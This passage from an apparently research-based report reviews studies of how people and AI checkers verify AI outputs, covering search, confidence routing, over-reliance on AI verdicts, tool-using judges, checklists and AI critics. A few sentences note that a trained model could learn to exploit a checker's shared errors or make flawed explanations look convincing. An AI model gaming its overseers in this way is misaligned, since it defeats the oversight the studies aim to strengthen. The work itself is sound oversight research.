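In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called an article true changed their verdict to false. Part of the change in experiments 2 to 4 could come from rating the same article twice, but experiments 1 and 5 assigned people to groups at random, which rules that out as a general explanation.

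People also believed more true articles after searching, but the approved set improves only if belief in true articles rises by a larger proportion than belief in false ones. In the first experiment, the approval rate for false articles rose by 19%. A 7.2-point rise for true articles would match that only if people had initially believed about 38% of them. Across the five experiments, people who had not searched believed 65 to 80% of true articles from mainstream sources. Searching therefore probably made the approved set slightly worse. Its clearest benefit was for true articles from low-quality sources, where belief rose by 23 points in the last experiment.

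Poor search results seem to explain much of the harm. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's search results. Of those who searched for information on a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site among the top ten results, compared with 15% for true articles. People believed false articles more often than the group that had not searched when at least a tenth of their results were unreliable, and about as often when every result came from a highly reliable site. This comparison can't prove that the results changed people's minds, because people who found better pages may have differed in other ways.

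The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another (a kappa of 0.42). When Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their verdict, the effects had the same direction, but two of the four they tested were no longer significant. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that internet searches lowered the average credibility of misleading videos' content from 2.2 to 1.9 on the researchers' index. The experiment had only 104 participants and compared their ratings before and after searching. The topic can't explain the difference from Aslett and colleagues' results, since their fourth experiment was also about COVID-19.

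None of these people were rating AI outputs. Searching may help more when an AI system invented the claim, because websites are unlikely to repeat it, and less when the system took the claim from the web, because the rater can find the same pages.

### How raters should search

Aslett and colleagues tested a general instruction to search, and in a further experiment a differently worded version had a similar effect. They did not test more specific instructions, though their results suggest some:

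1. **Write the claim as a neutral question before searching, without copying the output's wording.** Among searches about false articles, 77% of those that used the article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of the others. The gap remained when the researchers excluded the original article from the results (57% against 18%). One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches containing that phrase returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did.
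2. **Search again using words that a critic would use.** Dunn, in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, tried to get false claims past increasingly strict checking rules. The claim that scientists had conclusively shown precognition to exist passed a rule that required several reputable sources and another found by the rater. Dunn suspects that believers use the word "precognition" more than sceptics do, so searching for it favours their side. This was one person's worked example, and Dunn counted a source as support whenever someone could reasonably read it that way.
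3. **Find out who published a page before counting it, and count copies of one story as a single source.** Aslett and colleagues note that low-quality news sites often reuse one another's stories, so five matching results may contain only one piece of evidence.
4. **Leave the claim unverified if no reliable page settles it.** Offering this option is not enough by itself. Participants in the second experiment had it, yet among those who first chose it for a false article, more switched to true than to false after searching.

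The evidence is strongest for the advice on wording, because changing a query clearly changes what a search engine returns. It is still unclear whether raters who followed that advice would reach better verdicts. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in a headline, and they may also be worse at judging the results of a better query. A developer could test this by randomly choosing half the raters and having the rating software block any of their searches that copy a long phrase from the output. The test should include plenty of true but obscure claims, since raters who find little about a true claim may start rejecting it along with the false ones.

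## Letting AI systems do part of the checking

Searching takes raters a long time, and poor searches can leave them more convinced of a false claim. An AI system can search for them, and it can also read what it finds and give a verdict. There are three main ways to divide the work:

- A model finds the evidence, and a person judges the claim.
- A model judges every claim, and people judge the ones it is unsure about.
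- A model with tools such as a search engine judges everything.

As the model does more of the checking, each label takes fewer rater-hours but depends more on the model being right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried all three at Google DeepMind on the same set of sentences.

### How the checker works

The test set contains 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the gold label.

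The checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers fine-tuned on demonstrations written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotes. Software rejects any output whose quotes do not appear word for word in the search results.
4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim, and cites the quotes.
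5. It rates the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

In the paper's example, the checker splits a sentence about strawberries into the claims that they contain vitamin C and that they supply a significant part of a person's daily need for it. It finds one page that gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another that gives the vitamin C content of strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 grams, and rates both claims accurate.

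The checker repeats the process 50 times for every sentence, and on average about 33 attempts pass the formatting rules. The majority verdict among those attempts becomes its rating, and the share of attempts that agree becomes its confidence. If 30 of 40 valid attempts end in "accurate", its confidence is 75%. This measures how consistent the checker is, which is useful only if it is right more often when it is more consistent, as it was on these sentences.

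### Sending uncertain sentences to people

In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people hired through the recruitment site Prolific rated the sentences without the checker, though they could search online. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. A majority vote among raters (80.6% accurate in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix) was more accurate than one rater but less accurate than the checker.

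For each sentence, Jain and colleagues then kept the checker's rating when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote otherwise.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One rater without the checker | 75.1% |
| The checker | 87.7% |
| The checker, with uncertain sentences sent to unaided raters | 89.3% |
| The checker, with uncertain sentences sent to raters who saw its evidence | 91.3% |

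Routing sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the set. The checker was right on 60.5% of those sentences, and the unaided raters' majority vote was right on 71.3%. Raters who were less accurate than the checker overall could therefore still improve the labels, because they judged only the sentences that were hard for the checker.

The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. But routing beat the checker at a range of thresholds below 74%, so the improvement does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

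Routing leaves the checker's confident mistakes uncorrected. At 91.3% accuracy, roughly 168 of the 1,918 labels are wrong. Based on the reported accuracies, about 125 of those are ratings the checker was confident about. No rater saw them, so giving raters more help cannot correct them.

### Why evidence helped and verdicts misled

The second wave tested what to show raters of uncertain sentences. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without the checker, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 routed sentences. The study does not report the 45% directly, but it follows from the other two figures in that row.

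| Shown to the rater | All routed sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The bottom row shows over-reliance, meaning that a rater followed an assistant's wrong verdict but would have done better alone. The checker's reasoning and verdicts helped raters a lot when it was right and harmed them a lot when it was wrong. It was wrong on 40% of routed sentences, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The raters had read several warnings that the output could be misleading, and the verdicts were labelled as possibly incorrect.

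Showing raters quotes together with search results was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. A checker can find the right page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so leaving out the conclusion keeps the useful part of its work. The selection of quotes seems to matter, because raters who saw only the search results did no better than those who had no help. Raters who saw an overall verdict without reasoning or a confidence score did somewhat worse when the verdict was wrong, but the difference fell just short of significance.

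Paying raters more for accuracy did not stop them from over-relying on the checker. In a related test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the checker got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still accepted its mistakes.

An older experiment found the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had based the claims on Wikipedia and written them to be hard to judge. One group of workers saw only the claim. Three other groups also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those paragraphs, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that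 it was false.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, workers did about equally well with the paragraphs (73%) and the explanation (74%), but the explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53. Those averages alone would lead a developer to choose the explanation, even though workers with a wrong explanation did worse than workers with no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs. Workers who caught a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself, and a better model would contradict itself less often.

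Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not solve the problem. It raised the time to 2.7 minutes per claim, and the improvement from 35% to 43% was not statistically significant with only 16 people in each group.

Whether a developer should show explanations depends on how often they are right. If a is the share of right explanations, and the accuracies in the table stay the same, then

accuracy with explanations = 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a)

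accuracy with paragraphs = 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

The two are equal when a is about 0.70. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so explanations did slightly better. DeepMind's checker was right on 60.5% of the routed sentences, and at that rate the formulas give 66% with explanations and 69% with paragraphs. The tasks differ too much for the exact numbers to apply from one to the other, but this explains why evidence alone can help most on the claims a model finds hard, even if explanations look better across the whole set. The share of right explanations can also fall during training if the model being trained learns to produce claims that the explainer gets wrong.

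Two more recent studies support showing evidence. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people check AI-generated answers against a PDF. People who saw a model's explanation trusted and accepted the answers more, and caught fewer errors. People who saw retrieved passages accepted fewer answers than people who had only the PDF, with some tendency to reject too many. A developer who switches from explanations to passages should therefore also measure false rejections.

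In *Show me the evidence* (2026), non-experts saw a claim, an AI system's verdict and certainty, and an explanation, and could click to open the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the study, reports that participants opened the evidence less often when the explanation was in ordinary prose, but did turn to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is a sensible way to save time if raters can recognize bad explanations, but a system trained on human approval learns to make them look good. Making the rater open the evidence before seeing any verdict would avoid the problem.

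Low confidence might help identify some of the mistakes that raters make because of an AI system's help. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, found that wrong AI labels misled crowdworkers, but they were less confident when they made these mistakes. Si and colleagues' workers, however, were fairly confident even when wrong, so low confidence is at best a reason to get a second rating.

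### Why the benefit disappeared with practice

Jain and colleagues ran a third wave with the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Without the checker, individual raters got 82.7% of all sentences right, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. They got 74.1% of the routed sentences right, slightly more than raters in the second wave got with the checker's evidence. Seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, probably because the raters had learned to find and read good sources themselves.

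The checker's full output, including its confidence, now lowered accuracy on routed sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The more accurate a rater is than the checker, the more accuracy they lose by following it. The checker is right on 60.5% of the routed sentences, so a rater who adopted its verdict on a random quarter of them would lose 1.7 points if they would otherwise get 67.3% right, and 3.4 points if they would otherwise get 74.1% right.

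The average may also have risen because weaker raters left, and some people had practised on other teams' fact-checking projects. Either way, a developer cannot assume that the result of testing an assistant once on new raters will hold for the length of a contract.

Practice may also explain part of the difference between the 91.3% and the 89.3% that Jain and colleagues compared it with. The 89.3% comes from the first wave, when the raters were new. The 91.3% comes from a follow-up to the second wave, which was open to all earlier participants because the researchers needed more ratings per sentence for a majority vote. In the third wave, routing reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the evidence. The second wave gives the strongest support for the claim that quotes help, because its groups worked at the same time and shared no members.

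### What assistance does to throughput

Raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour in the first wave and an average of 14.2 in the second. This difference does not measure how much showing people evidence slows them down. The second wave used only sentences on which the checker's confidence was 75% or lower, and these were harder for people too. The 14.2 average also covers all ten groups, including the one without assistance. The unaided raters in the first wave could search the web, so the 25.2 figure includes any time they spent searching.

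Harder sentences probably don't fully explain the slow pace, since the third wave covered the full set again and averaged only 13.0 ratings an hour across four groups, three of them with assistance. In the second wave, raters with any form of assistance spent more time per sentence than the unaided group. Those who saw only search results took longest, without becoming more accurate. The checker gave raters more to read, though its selected quotes made some of that reading worthwhile.

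The time savings come from routing. If each sentence needs 5.5 ratings, the first wave's average, rating all 1,918 at 25.2 an hour takes about 419 hours. Rating only the 280 uncertain ones with evidence, at the follow-up's 14.8 an hour, takes about 104. Those 104 hours of rating yield about 67 more correct labels than the checker alone, or one for every hour and a half. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to run the checker 50 times per sentence.

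A model can save reading time by summarizing the evidence. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) had two groups of 100 crowdworkers judge 120 political statements on a six-level scale from "Pants On Fire" to "True". Both groups saw a list of search results for each statement. Clicking a result opened the full web page for one group and a summary focused on the statement for the other. The summaries were written by Llama 3 8B, a small model.

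Workers chose the same level as professional fact-checkers 31% of the time, both with full pages and with summaries. Six hundred judgements took 23.7 hours with full pages and 20.5 with summaries, so summaries allowed about 15% more judgements in the same working time. If a rating of "Mostly True" or "True" counts as approval, then based on the published counts, workers in both groups wrongly approved 25% of the statements that fact-checkers had put in the three lowest levels. Both groups approved 67% of the statements that fact-checkers had rated mostly true or true.

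The experiment shows that a summary is as useful as a full page to someone who reads quickly and looks no further. About 85% of the time, workers opened only the required minimum of one result per statement. A more careful rater might find a qualification in the full page that the summary omits. Majority votes were also slightly more accurate with full pages (42% against 38%), though not significantly. A cautious protocol could show summaries first and require raters to open the page for any claim that decides the verdict.

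### When people and a model disagree about support

A model can look worse than it is when compared with human labels, because the labels contain mistakes. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, studied this with answers from 45 systems at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference. Human assessors and GPT-4o each read a sentence from an answer and the first passage it cited, then recorded whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support.

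When assessors worked from scratch, their label matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. On a separate set of topics, where they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, they matched it 72% of the time. Seeing the labels may have helped assessors notice things they would have missed, or assessors may have just gone along with the model. Most of the increase came from fewer disagreements about partial support. The share of pairs that GPT-4o labeled full support and assessors labeled no support stayed at about 6%, so assessors still rejected what they considered the model's clearest mistakes.

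The researchers then had another person examine 537 of the disagreements from scratch. For topics that assessors had judged unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor only 31%. Assessors had overlooked supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes credited a passage with information it did not contain, perhaps because they already knew it. GPT-4o missed details at the ends of sentences, confused similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists", and gave partial credit to passages that only shared a theme with the sentence.

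GPT-4o was more lenient than the unaided assessors. Of the pairs they labelled as having no support, it rated 17% as fully supported and another 44% as partially supported. The assessors were wrong about some of these pairs, but a developer who uses such a model to approve citations should probably treat "partial support" as a failure until someone has checked it.

The model was also much better at ranking systems than at scoring single answers. Its citation scores for whole systems had a correlation of 0.88 with the assessors' scores, where 1 means identical rankings, but the correlation for individual answers was only 0.47. Like checking only a sample of claims, using the model is therefore safer for comparing systems than for labelling single answers.

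### Letting a model with tools decide

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, is the best-known procedure for checking long answers entirely with a model. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps and adapts them. A language model splits the answer into self-contained facts, drops any that are irrelevant to the question, searches the web for the rest, and decides whether the results support each one. A score computed from the counts of supported and unsupported facts can serve as a reward.

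The choice of search engine may matter less than expected. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a search of Wikipedia, and its counts still had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones. But the correlation is weaker for unsupported facts, which a developer most needs to catch, and two versions of one procedure can agree because they make the same mistakes.

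Findeis and colleagues built a judge that chooses the better of two answers. A language model first decides which tools would help: a fact-checker based on SAFE, a program that runs code, or a version of that program that checks calculations. It runs those tools on both answers and uses the results to choose between them. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge decides.

For long factual answers, the researchers generated 100 pairs and planted one to three errors in one answer of each pair. A simple judge, GPT-4o asked to pick the better text, chose the right answer 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. A second GPT-4o judge, whose longer instructions included writing its own answer first, was right 78% of the time without tools and only 80% with them. Better instructions alone brought most of the improvement that the tools did, at much lower cost. Human annotators chose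 the right answer 77% of the time when they made a choice, but called 18% of the pairs ties.

The results in mathematics were mixed. On 483 pairs from the RewardMATH set, tools raised the simple judge's accuracy from 75% to 93% and that of the judge with longer instructions from 88% to 93%. On 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the judge with longer instructions did better without tools. On competition programming problems, running the code raised the accuracy of the judge with longer instructions from 38% to 72%. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already right about 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.

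An AI judge also needs a procedure for using its tools. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter but none of the steps above, it did no better than without the tools and often failed to return a usable verdict. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may need less guidance. The comparison is still worth repeating with any new judge, since a better prompt may again be the simpler fix.

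### Errors that the checker shares

A checker is most dangerous when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. In the programming test, for example, every judge without tools did worse than chance, choosing the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time. The correct programs were existing solutions, while GPT-4 wrote all the incorrect ones, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured text resembling their own. Running the programs fixed much of this, because test results do not depend on which text the judge prefers.

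Shared errors may also explain the poor results on the 116 grade-school problems. The researchers chose problems that GPT-4o could not solve, paired each right answer with GPT-4o's wrong one, and had GPT-4o judge between them. A tool cannot help much if the judge misreads the problem and uses the tool to calculate the wrong thing. In fact-checking, a model also decides what the search results mean, and Findeis and colleagues' system does not check that decision.

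Choosing a checker from another developer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, and an independent person label the disagreements between GPT-4o and the original assessors. On topics judged from scratch, Llama's agreement with GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.29 for the person. Both models labelled about half of these cases "partial support", whereas the person gave half of them full support. The two models seem to share tendencies that a careful reader doesn't have.

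Training makes shared errors a larger proportion of the errors that remain. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and the checker shares 10 of them. The checker approves 90% of the shared errors and 10% of the others, so it approves 18 wrong outputs, a false approval rate of 18%. If training then removes three-quarters of the other errors and none of the shared ones, 32.5 errors remain, and the checker approves about 11 of them. The model now makes fewer errors, but the false approval rate has risen to 35%, even though the checker has not changed. If training also rewards the model for making more shared errors, the number of wrong approvals can rise too.

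Routing by confidence offers little protection against misconceptions that the checker shares with the trained model, because the checker may repeat them in all 50 attempts. The developer therefore needs to audit a random sample of confident verdicts after each round of training. In Jain and colleagues' study, about 7.6% of confident verdicts were wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, the developer would need to audit about 275 verdicts per round. Ordinary raters working alone could not do this audit, because they were wrong far more often than the checker on these sentences, and most of their objections would be mistakes. The auditors have to be at least as careful as the people who made the gold labels.

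## Checklists, critics and opposing arguments

A rater who sees an AI checker's verdict may follow it when it is wrong. A protocol can instead leave the verdict to the rater and have them look for errors before they form an overall opinion, using a checklist, an AI critic's list of possible faults, or arguments for opposing answers. All three methods take time and can lead raters to reject correct answers.

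### A checklist for justifications

Suppose a rater has a town council's report on speed cameras. The question is whether the report shows that the cameras reduced accidents, and an AI system answers:

> Yes. The council put cameras at the ten sites with the most accidents, and accidents there fell from 50 to 30 in the following year, a drop of 40%. The cameras therefore made the biggest difference where the danger was greatest.

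The first three sentences sound authoritative, and the figures match the report, so a check of the citations finds nothing wrong. A checklist can ask for more:

| Step | What the rater writes about this answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the strongest claim, the one that the conclusion most depends on, and check it. | Accidents fell from 50 to 30 at the sites with cameras. The report confirms this. |
| 2. Look for a gap. If all the evidence is true, could the conclusion still be false? | Yes. The council chose these sites after a bad year. Part of a bad year is usually bad luck, so accidents might have fallen anyway. |
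| 3. Say what would show the conclusion to be false. | A similar fall at sites without cameras. |
| 4. Look for that evidence, and for anything else the answer leaves out. | The report also lists the next ten sites, which got no cameras. Accidents there fell from 48 to 29, also about 40%. |

The rater enters an overall verdict only after completing all four steps, and in this case they reject the answer. Step 3 saves time because it identifies what to look for in the report. Each step should accept "nothing found" as an entry, because raters who are required to report a fault will report one even when the answer is good.

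This list is only an illustration. A developer would have to measure its effect on false approvals and false rejections, because most experiments with checklists come from the peer review of medical research.

### What peer reviewers miss

Peer reviewers advise a journal on whether to publish a paper. They usually know more about the subject than raters do, and they comment on long texts, whereas raters choose between short ones. Like raters, though, they have to find faults in confident arguments, and researchers have tested how well they do it.

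Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors of method. Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. Two groups then received short training, either face to face or from a self-study package. According to Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten trials, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of the nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7.

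Even that small benefit seems to fade. It had disappeared six months later, according to a summary of the same trial by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes innovation in scientific publishing. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Every test paper contained serious errors, so the trial can't show whether trained reviewers would also reject sound papers more often. Reviews took about 117 minutes with training and 109 without, which *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* treats as no real difference.

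Reviewers caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other planted error. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Finding the error may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or reviewers who already disliked the paper may have looked harder for reasons. Collecting specific errors before the verdict, as the sample checklist does, makes the second explanation less likely.

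### Suggesting a checklist and requiring one

Simply giving reviewers a checklist seems to achieve very little. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial at a Spanish medical journal. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. Some papers also went to a statistician, some had clinical reviewers who were given a reporting checklist, and some had both. Two evaluators scored each paper before and after revision, on a scale from 36 to 180, without knowing which group it was in.

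Across the 115 papers in the main analysis, adding a statistician raised the improvement by 5.5 points (95% interval 4.3 to 6.7). Suggesting a checklist raised it by 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1), which could easily be chance. The papers with a statistician had three reviewers instead of two, so a third reader of any kind might have helped somewhat. But the largest gains were in the statistical methods and the clarity of the results, which suggests that the statistician's skills mattered. The outcome was the quality of the revised paper, which depends on the authors as well as on what reviewers noticed.

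The letter only recommended the checklist, and nobody asked reviewers whether they had used it. Reminders did no better in two trials, covering 421 papers, that Cochrane combined. Journals emailed reviewers to remind them to check the items on a reporting checklist, and the share of items that papers reported adequately rose by 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

Results look very different when someone has to answer every item. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. After online training, each used a tool called COBPeer to review one paper. The tool divided eight areas of reporting into specific points, such as how the researchers had randomised patients, and the junior researchers answered yes or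 no to whether the paper reported each one. They also compared the trial's main outcome with the one its authors had registered in advance. Chauvin and colleagues compared the junior researchers' answers with the comments of the journals' own reviewers on the same papers, using experienced reviewers' judgement as the gold standard.

| | Junior researchers with COBPeer | Journals' reviewers |
|---|---|---|
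| Incomplete items flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Complete items wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Changed main outcomes flagged | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged main outcomes wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

The journals' reviewers complained about complete items slightly more often than about incomplete ones, so an editor could not infer from a lack of complaint that an item was complete. If half the items were incomplete, 51% of those the reviewers passed would be incomplete, compared with 19% of those the junior researchers passed. However, the junior researchers also rejected about two in five of the complete items.

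This comparison favors the checklist because the journals' reviewers had a whole paper to judge and weren't asked to comment on each of these items, while the junior researchers were trained for this task and had nothing else to do. Most of the items also involve checking whether information is present, which is easier than judging whether an argument is sound. Comparing the outcome with the trial register is closer to verifying a justification, because it requires opening an outside source, and the checklist group still missed 39% of the changes on that item. Chauvin and colleagues asked the junior researchers to finish within 30 minutes but did not record how long they took, so the effect on throughput is unknown.

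Checklists can also score outputs with no human rater. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues had a model turn each user's instruction into a list of requirements. An AI judge scored every response on each requirement, with help from small programs where code could test it, and the combined score became the training reward. Unlike training with ordinary reward models, this made the model follow instructions better on every benchmark they tried. But the requirements come from the instruction, so they mainly check whether a response did what the user asked. The answer about speed cameras would satisfy a list that required a clear verdict, figures from the report and a short explanation.

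### Requirements and assumptions

Another kind of checklist covers the requirements an answer must meet and the assumptions behind it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested one at Microsoft Research for an AI agent that finds information using a web browser. When asked how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, the agent might assume, without saying so, that the family lives outside the state. The new interface listed such assumptions and the task's requirements. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, with links to the relevant step and screenshot.

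Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged four of the agent's answers with this interface and four with the usual log of its actions. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| | Usual log | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
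| Confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The accuracy gain is two more correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers (46%) under each interface, so both extra correct verdicts came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. The 41-second saving is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the rise in misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a tick. In an earlier test of three designs, participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A rating protocol could keep the requirements and assumptions but leave the boxes empty,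 so that the rater has to open the evidence before ticking anything.

### Critics that point to faults

Few raters will think of every way an answer could be wrong, so a critic can suggest some. Unlike a checker that judges the whole output, the critic points to particular faults, which the rater can then verify. This helps if confirming a fault takes less work than finding it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques help raters find faults in summaries of one aspect of a text. They trained language models on human-written critiques. Raters then saw a passage of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens and a summary, and listed as many faults in the summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came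 from the model itself, from people summarising honestly, or from people who had deliberately included a subtle fault.

Raters working alone found the intended fault in the deliberately misleading summaries 27% of the time, compared with 45% with the critic's help. Those with the critic took only slightly longer, mainly because they wrote more critiques. The improvement is encouraging, although even with the critic, raters missed the intended fault more often than they found it.

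With assistance, raters wrote more invalid critiques as well as more valid ones. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of unaided critiques and 71% of assisted ones to be valid. The average number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and these figures imply that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. If a rater rejects an answer after accepting one serious fault, the number of invalid critiques matters as well as their share. Raters also gave the model's own summaries lower scores with assistance (4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6), and the experiment can't show how many of those lower scores were deserved.

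A critique that reports no flaws is limited evidence that an answer is sound. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could recognise a flawed answer with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models, so a model may detect a flaw that its critique doesn't explain to the rater.

### Real and invented bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They used human feedback to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quoted parts of an answer and commented on each. Contractors planted subtle bugs in answers written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should find.

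The human reviewers in the comparison were contractors who had helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software and the difficulty of the bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, which an earlier rater had found, raters preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

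CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. When contractors could edit its critiques, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false or trivial complaints. They often deleted comments and more rarely added them. The combination helped because the model found bugs that people had missed and people removed some of its mistakes.

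Critics that named more problems caught more real bugs and made more false claims. McAleese and colleagues turned this into an adjustable setting. For each answer their software generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produces longer and more thorough critiques, but also more false alarms. It was unclear which setting would produce the best training labels, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each one.

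The measures used earlier for approvals show what is at stake. Let d be the share of wrong outputs in which the critic names a real fault and the rater accepts it, and h the share of right outputs in which the critic invents a fault and the rater believes it. If a rater rejects any output with an accepted fault, and the critic's success doesn't depend on what the rater would have done alone, then

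new false approval rate = f(1 − d)

new approval rate for right outputs = t(1 − h)

Whenever d is larger than h, the approved set gets smaller, but a larger share of its outputs are right. Suppose f = 0.40, t = 0.80, half of the outputs are right, and raters accept 90% of real faults and 50% of invented ones. A cautious critic names a real fault in 50% of the wrong outputs and invents one in 10% of the right ones. A talkative critic names a real fault in 70% of the wrong outputs and invents one in 50% of the right ones.

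| | Wrong outputs approved, per 100 outputs | Right outputs approved, per 100 outputs | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Cautious critic | 11 | 38 | 22% |
| Talkative critic | 7 | 30 | 20% |

Switching from the cautious critic to the talkative one avoids about four more wrong approvals but loses eight right answers. A developer who measured only bugs caught would choose the talkative one. Requiring raters to confirm each fault by checking the source or running the code would lower h, and probably matters more than the length of the list.

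In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of the answers didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the problem substantially lowered their rating. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the first covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and a persuasive critique can itself lower a rating. Still, this is an inexpensive way to choose which approved answers to review again.

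### Why debate experiments disagree

A critic argues only against an answer, whereas in a debate two people or AI systems argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Whether debate helps human judges seems to depend on what else they can see and what researchers compare it with.

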